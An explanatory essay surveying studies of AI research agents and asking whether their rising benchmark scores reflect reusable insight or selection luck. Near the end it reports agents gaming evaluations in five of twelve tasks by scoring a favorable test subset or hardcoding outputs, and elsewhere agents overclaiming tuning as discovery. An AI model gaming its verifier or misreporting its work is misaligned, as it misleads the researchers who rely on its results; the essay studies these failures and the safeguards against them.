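# Do AI research agents produce reusable insight or only better scores?

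## What research agents produce and what "insight" means

An AI research agent is a system, built on a large language model, that plans experiments, runs them and interprets the results over many steps with little or no human help. The model proposes ideas and writes code. The surrounding software, called the harness, gives the model tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts a chatbot, which answers queries, with an agent, which is given a goal, breaks it into steps, and can call databases, run code and correct errors along the way.

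Much of this work happens in machine learning because experiments there are training runs, which a computer can grade within minutes. A successful run ends with a better score than it began with, but even a very good score doesn't show whether anyone has learned something that would hold elsewhere.

Researchers use the names for these systems loosely. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who built the robot scientist Adam, distinguishes three kinds: assistants that work under close human direction, agentic systems that carry out computational research by themselves, and "AI Scientists" that also revise their hypotheses in light of results. Research agents mostly belong in the second category. King adds that a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI Scientist.

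### One turn of the loop

The simplest case is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. The agent gets a small but real setup for training a language model and works on it overnight. Three files matter (Karpathy, 2026). The agent can change anything in the file that holds the model and its whole training procedure, but it must not edit the one that prepares the data and contains the evaluation code. The human writes the third file, a page of plain instructions.

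In each cycle, the agent looks at the code and its past attempts, then picks a change to try, such as a different setting or a new kind of layer. It edits the training file and starts a run, which always stops after five minutes. A program called the verifier then automatically scores the attempt. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. If not, it goes back to the previous version. Either way, it adds a line to the log and begins again. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, so the human wakes up to a record of roughly a hundred.

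The score in autoresearch is validation bits per byte. The verifier takes text that the model did not train on and computes −log₂ *p* for each token (a word fragment the model reads), where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token when predicting what came next. It then adds up these values and divides by the length of the text in bytes, so better predictions give a lower score. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair between models with different vocabularies.

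Karpathy let an agent run like this for two days. It did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, and the same changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Some critics said this was AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large labs have used for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, since a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) later compared a version of the loop with classical methods and found it competitive, though not better than the best of them.

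Systems at the other end of the range write whole papers. The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues presented in August 2024, generated an idea, changed the code, ran the experiments, drew the plots, wrote the manuscript and then passed it to an AI judge, a language model that grades work against written criteria. *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, AI Engineer's guide for practitioners, notes that the system's demonstrations still started from experimental templates written by humans. A manuscript from its successor scored above the acceptance bar at a 2025 workshop. The AI Scientist differs most from Autoresearch in the last step of the loop. Autoresearch leaves a log, while The AI Scientist leaves pages of prose about what works and why, and no verifier checks its explanations.

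Research agents that compare candidates usually choose between them by a single number. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) catalogues 139 public code repositories as they stood in June 2026. In 85 of them, one number decides between candidates. Another 47 compare no candidates, and the remaining seven choose in some other way. The catalogue is not a random sample, since most entries came from existing lists, and some entries are benchmarks or libraries rather than working agents. But 85 of the 92 repositories that compare candidates is a large enough majority that better sampling would probably not reverse it.

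### Four things that can come out of one change

In an invented example, an agent is trying to improve a small language model using five-minute training runs. It halves the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, falls from 0.998 to 0.990 bits per byte. The agent writes in its log that smaller batches improve training.

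A later researcher can do little with the score of 0.990 except compare it with other scores from the same setup. Karpathy warns that even these scores are not comparable across computing platforms, because a fast machine gets through more training in five minutes than a slow one.

The artifact is anything the run leaves behind, such as the edited training file, the log and the trained model. Someone else can run, copy, sell or build on it. But they can't tell from the file whether to keep the small batches when training a model ten times the size.

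A finding is a claim about what happens under stated conditions. Here it might be that halving the batch size lowers the loss by about 0.008 for this model and this data, given five minutes on this machine. The finding can be wrong even if the logged score is correct, for example if the 0.990 came from a lucky run. A later researcher can test a finding, and can rely on a well-tested one in setups close to the original.

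Then there is the explanation of why the smaller batch helps. Perhaps the model gets too few updates in five minutes, and smaller batches allow about twice as many. If so, the gain should fade when training lasts a day, and it should vanish if both versions get the same number of updates. Or perhaps updates based on less text are noisier and the noise itself helps, in which case the gain should remain even when the number of updates is the same. Or perhaps the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) happened to suit the smaller batch, and the old batch size would do just as well with a learning rate of its own. All three explanations are consistent with a score of 0.990, but they have different implications for the person with the bigger model.

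AI Engineer draws nearly the same lines, between optimizing an artifact, finding a repeatable regularity and explaining it. It traces the split between laws and explanations to a 1984 report on BACON, an early program that searched for laws in numerical data. Under this scheme, Autoresearch is bounded optimization. That seems right about the loop but slightly unfair to some of its results. According to VentureBeat, Karpathy said that the agent had caught oversights in attention scaling and regularization that he had missed when working by hand. Identifying such an oversight also explains why fixing it helps. Anyone who learns that part of a model lacked regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, can check their own code for the same gap.

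### From a score to a finding

Several ordinary checks separate a finding from a lucky number.

The baseline is the existing method or result that a researcher compares the new one against. In the example, it is the old batch size. The comparison is fair only if both versions received comparable tuning. Tuning means adjusting settings until the score rises on one task, without claiming to explain why it rose.

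A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. The same code run with ten seeds gives ten slightly different losses, and if these scatter by 0.01, a gain of 0.008 from a single run is little evidence of a real improvement. The problem grows with the number of attempts. If an agent tries a hundred changes that have no effect, the best-scoring one will on average look better by about two and a half standard deviations of that scatter. An agent that can edit the whole training file can also change the seed and keep a lucky one.

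A held-out test uses data, tasks or settings that the agent cannot access until it has finished its work. The validation text in autoresearch is no longer held out after a night's work. The model never trains on it, but the agent has used it to make a hundred decisions about which changes to keep, and some of those changes may help only on that text.

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see what that part contributes. When a method combines 20 changes, researchers use ablations to find out which ones matter. The result holds only for the configuration tested, since a change that does nothing alone may help when combined with others.

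A rerun executes the same code again to see whether the same numbers come out. A replication rebuilds the study from its description to see whether the same conclusion holds. People mix these up, but a rerun repeats any bug in the original code, so the numbers will match even if the bug made them wrong.

### What makes an insight reusable

A reusable insight is a finding together with an explanation that lets another person or agent predict or build something in a case the original agent did not test. This definition depends only on what others can do with the explanation, so we can apply it without settling whether the agent understands anything. Reusability is a matter of degree. An explanation that works for one other model is useful, but much less so than one that works for a hundred.

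Karpathy's 20 changes are a borderline case between reusable insight and a better score. They carried over to a larger model, so they are more than a lucky score. But the 11% gain is for all the changes together, and without an explanation for it, the only way to find out whether they work on a third model is to test them.

Philosophers have long argued over this gap. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), held that explanation and prediction share one logical form. In both, a person derives an event from general laws and particular conditions, and the only difference is whether the event has already happened. The standard counterexample is a barometer, whose falling reading predicts a storm quite well but does not explain it, and forcing the needle down will not bring rain. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), concluded that an explanation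 has to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The rival explanations of the batch size agree about the run that took place but disagree about what would have happened in other runs.

Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) argues that understanding also depends on the person. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and when the explanation fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. One test of intelligibility is whether they can see roughly what the theory's characteristic consequences are without doing the exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as many moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed box must raise the pressure. Likewise, someone who understands that the small model had too few updates can see, before running anything,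 that the advantage should shrink in a longer run.

This makes understanding a skill. It needs to be one because, as J. D. Trout warned in 2002, the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to the truth, since hindsight and overconfidence also produce it. A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any result, including a false one, so a convincing paragraph in an agent's write-up is weak evidence of understanding. A correct prediction about an untried case is much stronger evidence.

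How much this should matter depends on what research is for. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that the central aim of science is to understand nature. They worry less about malicious use of AI than about people generating papers without understanding them. They also build research agents. When they asked their agent Denario to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity well behaved, it identified them on its own. That result is a claim about structure, which physicists can use in other work.

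### An old complaint in machine learning

Human researchers had this problem before AI agents did. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt listed four bad habits of machine learning papers, including the failure to identify where the gains come from. A typical paper of the time proposed several changes at once, reported a better score and credited the most interesting change. Sometimes the gain came from tuning instead. For instance, Gábor Melis and colleagues had shown that the LSTM, an older language model design, beat several newer ones when all were tuned equally thoroughly.

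Lipton and Steinhardt recommended ablations but wrote that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that studying a model's errors or robustness can teach as much. They also criticized papers that present speculation as explanation. An agent that writes its own discussion section can easily do the same, and one that makes 20 edits and reports only the total gain leaves it unclear which edits produced that gain.

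### When a working artifact is enough

Many engineers would be unconcerned by this, and they have a case, because a company can benefit from a better model without having a theory of it. Kahn quotes Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, and that doing this at the scale of the leading labs is "just engineering". Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model trained on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments overnight.

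History also supports their view, with several cases in which a working artifact came first and gave people something to explain. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of their efficiency in 1824. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before John Vane worked out how it acts in 1971. In machine learning, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, in 2015 with an explanation of why it speeds up training. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues produced evidence that the explanation was wrong, although networks with batch normalization did train faster.

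The argument works best when people will use a result under the conditions in which they tested it. If a piece of code gives correct answers twice as fast on the chip where it will run, the test has measured what matters. The argument gets weaker as the conditions of use differ more from those of the test. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, develops new algorithms from the highest scorers of each round, and the company has used its results in designing its chips. But in fields such as materials science, Google DeepMind treats the top scorers as leads, because somebody still has to make the material, such as a catalyst, and measure it.

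Even a project whose only goal is speed may need more than a score. The training code in autoresearch is a cut-down version of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models, which has a public leaderboard for the fastest training. To get on the leaderboard, a change must beat the record and also be principled enough to work across models of different depths. Nanochat is used to train a whole series of models, so a trick that works on only one of them is not much use. Most research also needs to produce results that generalize, since other people will want to apply them in settings the original researchers never tried.

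A claimed result counts as understood, and not merely tuned, to the extent that someone can answer these questions about it:

1. Is the gain larger than the scatter between seeds, given how many changes the agent tried?
2. Did the baseline get as much tuning, computing time and data as the new version?
3. Does the gain show up on a held-out test?
4. Which change produces it, and does that change still help without the others?
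5. Does a rerun give the same numbers, and does a replication reach the same conclusion?
6. Why does it work, and what other reasons would fit the same score?
7. Where should the gain grow, shrink or disappear if the stated reason is right, and did anyone write that down before looking?
8. Has someone used the explanation to predict or build something in a case the agent never tested, and did it work?

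## What a rising score shows

An agent that keeps every edit with a better score takes one noisy measurement of each candidate, keeps the best candidate and reports its score. One run of a training script gives an imprecise but unbiased estimate of how good the script is, but the best of a hundred runs gives an overestimate because the agent chose that run for its score.

### The best of a hundred noisy runs

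Suppose an agent makes N changes and none of them does anything. Each score is then the baseline's true score plus noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Let Xᵢ be the amount by which noise flatters run i, and let M be the largest of these amounts. If the noise follows a normal distribution, then for any positive number t:

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t·Xᵢ)] = N·exp(t²s²/2)

The first step works because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. The last step is a standard fact about normal distributions. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln N).

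Suppose the standard deviation s is 0.002 bits per byte and the agent tries 100 useless changes. The bound is then about 0.006, and the exact average for 100 independent runs is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.005. The agent would therefore report a gain of about 0.005, on average, without having improved anything. Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds would, on average, erase that gain. The apparent gain grows slowly with more attempts, reaching about 0.008 for 10,000 useless changes.

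The log of such a night would look like progress. When no change matters, each of the first k runs is equally likely to be the best of them, so the kth run sets a record with probability 1/k. If the baseline counts as the first run, the expected number of accepted "improvements" is about four. Most would come early and the gains would tail off later, as they often do in real research.

The loop also rejects good edits. If the record is 0.005 better than the true baseline because of luck, an edit that improves the baseline by 0.002 needs more than 0.003 of luck to beat the record, which happens about one time in fifteen.

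In practice some changes do help, so the winning score usually reflects both real improvement and luck. The bias hardly matters when the real effects are many times larger than s. Late in a search, though, the effects are often about the size of s, and then no one can tell from the winning score alone how much of the gain is real.

### Retesting the winner

The remedy that takes the least compute is to rerun the winner and the baseline with fresh seeds. Five runs of each would shrink the standard error of the difference to about 0.0013 in the example, which is small enough to expose a false gain of 0.005. In autoresearch, the ten runs take fifty minutes.

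Rerunning with new seeds only controls for luck in training. An edit that happens to suit the validation text will keep its advantage under every seed, so the winning edit should also be tested on held-out text. It should be tested only once, because an agent that sees the result and tries again is using the test set as validation data.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) built this rule into its harness. Its agents, all running on GPT-5.4, saw only validation results for 100 steps on each of 18 machine learning tasks. The harness then took the version with the best validation score and tested it once. Autoresearch's keep-if-better loop improved on the baseline by 0.192 on average, as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. The best tree search, which keeps several lines of work open, improved on it by 0.193. Much of what the simple loop found therefore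 also worked on unseen data. The averages slightly overstate every agent's improvement, because *FML-bench* counted any result below the baseline as zero.

Reporting the number of attempts also helps, because readers can work out how much luck to expect. A gain of 0.005 after three attempts is much better evidence of real improvement than the same gain after a hundred. A random search with the same budget has roughly as many chances to get lucky as the agent, so any lead the agent has over it is mostly free of this bias.

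### Agents against older optimizers

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* includes a random search of this kind. Hyperparameters are settings that a person normally fixes before training, such as the model's depth or learning rate. In March 2026, the researchers extracted 14 hyperparameters from the autoresearch training file and gave each method three runs, each with 24 hours of training on one GPU. Some language model agents could adjust only those 14 settings, while others could rewrite the code. Every search started from a score of about 0.991, where lower is better.

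| Method | What it could change | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
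| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Random search gained almost 0.004 without any intelligence, which was more than the agent confined to 14 settings gained. Freedom to edit the code helped a lot. The paper ranks TPE above the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6, but their scores differ by 0.0002 and each varied by ten times that much between repeats, so I would call it a tie. Both are clearly ahead of random search.

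The classical methods keep a running summary of what they have tried. CMA-ES tracks the center, width and shape of a region of promising settings and moves that region toward whatever scored well. TPE models which values the good runs shared and which the bad runs shared. The language models had only a list of past trials in the prompt, and the smaller ones made poor use of it. Two versions of LLAMBO, a method in which a language model predicts how candidate settings will score, had every earlier crash in their prompts and still ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of runs. Random search, which doesn't learn from past trials, ran out of memory in 56%. The 14-setting agent in the table avoided crashes by barely changing its settings, with an average step a tenth the size of CMA-ES's.

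Centaur, the researchers' own hybrid, gives the language model a summary of the search, which it otherwise lacks. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the model is given the proposal, the center, width and shape of the distribution it came from, the five best configurations and the last 20 results, and it can override the proposal. CMA-ES learns from the outcome either way. In one trial that set a new record, the model changed the batch size from 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and picked a memory-saving attention pattern. CMA-ES has no such information in advance. But when the 27-billion-parameter model handled 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, close to where it started.

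These agents had no tools for looking things up, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 in a July study, *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. Their agent, Sara, can query and reconfigure a statistical optimizer between trials, and it did substantially better than Centaur. On test functions with no description, Sara roughly matched a standard optimizer, while the other language-model methods, including Centaur, sometimes did worse than random sampling. Brunzema and colleagues had to disguise these functions because Sara and LLAMBO could otherwise solve a well-known one on the first try, since its optimum lies at the center of the search space. A score on the undisguised function would have reflected a lucky coincidence or the model's memory rather than its ability to search.

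### Agents on scientific benchmarks

Tuning a small language model leaves limited room for insight. In *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues gave agents more room. They collected 20 benchmarks from 11 fields, including carbon forecasting, RNA design and power grids, and reproduced the best published model for each. An agent then had 12 hours and eight GPUs to beat each model, without access to the test data. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4%. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published result, but margins of about 1% deserve some caution because picking the best of four agents by test score also selects for luck.

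The larger gains are real. When Zhong and colleagues ran Opus three more times on six of the benchmarks, it reproduced most of the gains at nearly the same size. The gains also came from more than hyperparameter tuning. When Opus was restricted to tuning, with the same budget, it gained 1.4% on a chemistry benchmark, compared with about 12% without the restriction, and 4.3% on images of Mars, compared with 46%.

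The agents mostly used their freedom to do standard engineering. They built deeper models, used stronger pretrained components, augmented data, and chose better learning-rate schedules. They often described these as creative ideas. Claude Code repeatedly treated the cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve and has been common practice for years, as a creative breakthrough. Runs also narrowed over time. An agent might find a helpful activation function in the first hour and spend the remaining time tuning seeds and learning rates around it. Trying seeds until one scores well is the same useless search as in the worked example, except that the agent does it deliberately.

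Zhong and colleagues then wrote three sets of instructions to counter these habits. The first told the agent to review the literature before touching the code, act as a "crazy research scientist" who despises hyperparameter tuning, and run its boldest ideas first. The second told it to keep the GPUs busy and diagnose failed runs instead of dropping them. The third interrupted the agent every hour with questions such as whether a domain expert would find the current experiment interesting. With all three, the average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex.

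The ideas also changed, at least in some cases. On the power-grid benchmark, Opus trained the model directly on the physics, which was possible because the error measure follows from Kirchhoff's laws and needs no labeled data. It then used the model's prediction as a starting point for solving the power-flow equations, and cut the error by 91%, compared with 64% without the instructions. This is closer to a reusable insight than anything else in the study, because the reasoning should apply to other systems with known physical laws.

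I don't expect the doubling to carry over in full to new tasks. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on these same benchmarks, so the benchmarks are a kind of validation set, as the paper acknowledges. Codex also got worse on several of the benchmarks, including the power grid.

### How far validation scores drift from test scores

If selection bias matters in practice, agents' validation scores should be better than their test scores. Sometimes they are much better. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. It developed its method on results from six models, while the researchers withheld a seventh. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

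Something similar happened when Zhong and colleagues let Codex work on carbon forecasting for three days. It blended 1,449 sets of predictions in hundreds of small steps, each chosen to lower the validation error. That error ended up 37% better than the baseline, and the test error 25% worse. (The paper labels the first figure as the ensemble's and the second as a single model's, so part of the gap may come from comparing different things.)

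Most measured gaps are smaller. Many come from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the website Kaggle, where researchers can compare the submission an agent chose with the best one it had. In 2025, Edan Toledo and colleagues found that choosing by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. People generally attribute this to overfitting. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (January 2026) reported that validation scores were an accurate guide to test performance only 72.2% of the time, and attributed this to both overfitting and differences between the datasets.

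Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested the overfitting explanation in March and mostly rejected it. In earlier systems, agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a candidate could win through an easy split or a bug in its evaluation code. When the researchers reproduced this setup, results peaked early and then declined. They then fixed the splits in advance, hid the labels, scored every candidate outside the agent's control and used a separate set of data to choose the final candidate. With these measures, the decline disappeared, and after 72 hours the agents ranked 18.4 percentile points higher against the human competitors than without them.

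Choosing the winner on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the separate set, which is hard to explain if the agents had been overfitting to that data. The chosen submission was still about 4 percentile points below the best available one.

The newest figures, from October, are similar. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports that with the open model GLM 5.2, the chosen submission fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best available one when the harness picked the best of many independent attempts. The gap was 1.9 points for one long session with a single agent, perhaps because the agent reused the same validation code throughout. Running three sessions in parallel produced better submissions, but the one chosen at the end was not clearly better. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm, because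 the "best available" submission is also selected by a noisy score, this time on the test set.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for why ordinary agent searches overfit so little: the winning strategies can be stated so briefly that they have little room for quirks of the validation set. Across eight datasets, validation and held-out scores for the paper's Claude-based agents stayed close together over up to several hundred iterations. Bertran, Roth and Wu then summarized each winning strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

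They also told the agent only whether each attempt beat the previous best, and it did as well as with full scores. This permits a guarantee much like the bound on lucky runs. With T attempts, the first j improvements can fall in at most Nⱼ = C(T−1, j−1) different arrangements. If n is the number of validation examples and δⱼ is the accepted chance of error, the validation accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most √(ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ)/(2n)). With 50 attempts and 5,000 examples, this limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The actual gaps on five classification datasets were between 0 and 1.9 points.

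The same agents overfit badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. Short summaries were not enough to reproduce those gains, so trying to reproduce a suspicious score from a short summary is a useful test.

Together with the study of scientific benchmarks, this result is mixed evidence that agents produce reusable insight. Strategies fit into 32 tokens because another model can already interpret the words. Familiar techniques carry over to new data partly because they are familiar, so an agent can pass a held-out test without finding anything new.

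### What a score does establish

A verifier is sound if it computes what it is supposed to and the agent can change the result only by submitting better work. Many research repositories don't meet this standard as released. In a pilot on 12 unmodified tasks, Zhong and colleagues saw agents game the evaluation in five, for example by scoring only a favorable part of the test set or hardcoding the outputs. After they moved the test data and scoring out of the agents' reach, their auditors found no such cases.

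If the verifier is sound, a score proves that a program exists that reaches this number under these conditions. When the check is exact, as with a proof checker or a puzzle whose solution a computer can confirm, the score has no noise and therefore no bias, however many attempts the agent needed. When the check is noisy, a single held-out test with enough data and seeds supports nearly the same claim, with a margin of error.

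A rising score shows improvement only in what the verifier measures. The original power-grid benchmark ignores how long a method takes, so an agent could get a near-perfect score by calling a conventional solver, the slow step that the machine learning model was meant to replace. Opus's 91% came from this version, and its method ended with some equation-solving. The three-day runs used a much larger grid and penalized slow answers. In those runs, Codex arrived at the same idea of using the model's prediction as a starting point for a solver, and cut the error by 99.5%. Codex's result is much better evidence for the idea because time spent in the solver now counted against the score.

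## Whether an improvement holds in new settings and at larger scale

A held-out test usually changes only the examples. The task, the model and the length of training stay the same as during the search, so a program that suits only those conditions can still pass. Fresh seeds and held-out examples improve the estimate of a method's gain over its baseline under the search conditions, but they don't measure the gain under other conditions. A transfer test does, so it is the first test that can distinguish a method from a tuned instance, meaning a program whose settings happen to fit one case.

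An improvement can be tested on data from another source, on a different task, with a larger model or with longer training. It may hold under one of these changes but not another. For instance, the gain from a smaller batch size may carry over to new text but not to a training run that lasts a day.

### Closing the easy routes to a better score

An agent can raise its score in several settings without finding a better method, for example by making the model bigger. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to prevent this. The benchmark has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, and in each task the agent must improve one component, such as an optimizer or a loss function.

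To build a task, Lyu and colleagues take a working codebase and let the agent edit only a part just large enough to hold every established strong method for the problem. Settings that all methods share, such as the batch size, must stay within fixed ranges, but the agent can freely change settings that belong to the method, such as the learning-rate schedule when the task is to design an optimizer. The researchers then implement at least three strong human methods in the editable part and revise the task if any of them fails to reproduce its published performance. This check shows that the restriction leaves room for good methods, and it prevents a badly implemented baseline from making the agent look better than it is. When the agent can change the model itself, the evaluator also counts the trainable parameters and rejects any model above a cap.

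Every submission has to work in at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes. Where full-scale training would cost too much, the researchers shrink the experiment, but only to a size at which known methods still rank in their published order. This check is sensible, but a new method could still lose its advantage at a size nobody tested.

The restrictions affected the results. Without the cap, average scores did not consistently rise, but some oversized models beat the best human method. Widening the editable part made the agents perform worse, because they changed unrelated code and introduced errors. In the autoresearch comparison, agents did much better with the whole training file than with 14 settings, which left no room for a new method. The editable part of an MLS-Bench task already has that room, so the two results are compatible.

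### Why one bad setting should count

Accuracy, loss and robot performance have different units, so Lyu and colleagues convert each metric to a common scale on which the worst human baseline gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. For a metric with a natural limit, the score is

((x − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

where γ is the exponent that gives the best baseline exactly 0.5. If the baselines range from 70% to 80% accuracy and the limit is 100%, γ is ln 0.5 / ln(1/3), or about 0.63. A submission with 85% accuracy then scores 0.65.

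The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in each setting. A method that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.33, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.43. The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 beats a human method that scores 0.5 in every setting if the arithmetic mean is used (0.63 to 0.5), but loses to it under the geometric mean (0.43 to 0.5). A method that does no better than the worst baseline in even one setting gets zero for the whole task.

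### How agents compare with human methods

Each agent saw the full code of the human baselines and could run up to three tests before choosing its final submission. Scores are out of 100, and the best human baselines averaged 42.6. This average is below 50 because different baselines often do best on different metrics or settings.

| Model | First test | Final submission | Areas where it beat the human baselines (of 12) |
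|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 0 |

The averages combine research areas with very different results. Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 in optimization and theory, compared with 41.3 for the human baselines, but it scored 27.6 in trustworthy learning, which includes privacy and resistance to attacks, compared with 45.6 for the baselines.

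Newer models have closed much of this gap. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, July 2026) reports scores on a 30-task subset, MLS-Bench-Lite: 49.9 for Claude Fable 5, 48.3 for Kimi K3, 46.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 42.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.4 for GLM-5.2 and 35.5 for GPT-5.5. These scores are not directly comparable with the 42.6 on the full set. Still, the human average is below 48 in all 12 areas, so Fable 5 is probably close to the best human baselines on the subset and may be ahead of them. Part of the rise may come from the harness. Moonshot ran the models in coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, while Lyu and colleagues allowed eight actions and a single test for the models they tested only on the subset.

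A harder test from October gives similar results. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take the code released with a paper, delete the part that implements the paper's contribution, and ask an agent to write a replacement that beats the original. The 48 tasks span 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. In one task, on attention in video generation, the replacement must run in at most 96% of the deleted code's time and keep the picture quality within narrow limits.

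The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit any number of patches and see how each scores on a set of development workloads. It then chooses a final patch, which the judge runs on a larger set that includes new seeds, queries or input graphs. The run passes only if the patch beats the original on every metric and every workload. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. On 16 of the tasks, no agent passed a single run. Most runs that beat the original on the combined score still missed at least one threshold, so the combined score alone would have exaggerated how often agents produced a reliable replacement.

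In one task, agents redesigned a circuit that decides which data packet a network switch sends next. The circuit keeps its priorities in a tree, and the final test included a larger tree than the agents had seen during development. Only Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol passed. In the original circuit, the slowest step begins with reading from memory a counter that an earlier operation may have just changed. Opus moved the counters into registers, so no operation on the development trees has to wait for a memory read. That explains the improvement, and an engineer could look for the same delay in other circuits.

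The most reusable idea that Mang and colleagues describe did not stand out in the scores. It concerns private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without the server learning which one. In the original scheme, every reply includes a check value for each group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but requesting it alone would reveal an earlier lookup. An agent running Muse Wonder 1.0 found that only two groups' values could have changed, and that the user already knows which two. Two checksums are then enough to recover the missing value, just as they let some disk arrays rebuild two failed disks. This shrank the lookups far more than any other passing run, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller saving. The researchers found the idea only by reading the patches.

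### Tuning or inventing

An agent can beat a baseline in several settings by tuning alone. To compare tuning with invention, Lyu and colleagues gave the same models two prompts, one asking for a new method and one asking for engineering improvements. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both. The weaker models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds. Lyu and colleagues claim that agents in general find tuning easier than invention, but their results support this only for the weaker models.

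Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined the baselines they had been shown and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why they should help. GPT-5.4 produced the most unusual structures but overclaimed their novelty, while Opus 4.6 tended toward careful tuning. DeepSeek and Qwen tended to search over hyperparameters and present the result as a discovery. More original methods did not always work better. On a task about normalizing signals inside a model that predicts its environment, Qwen blended two existing techniques and got the clearest gain of the five agents, while a more original gating scheme did not consistently beat the baselines.

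Chi, Li and colleagues (*AI4AI-Bench*, August 2026) found that agents' submissions scored higher when they changed how a model learns. The agents had four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research repositories, guided by a quick metric. For the eight tasks that involve training, the researchers then used the submitted code to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored it with a hidden evaluator. On their scale, 0.1 is the repository's own algorithm and 1.0 is a perfect result. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent's changes made the repository worse.

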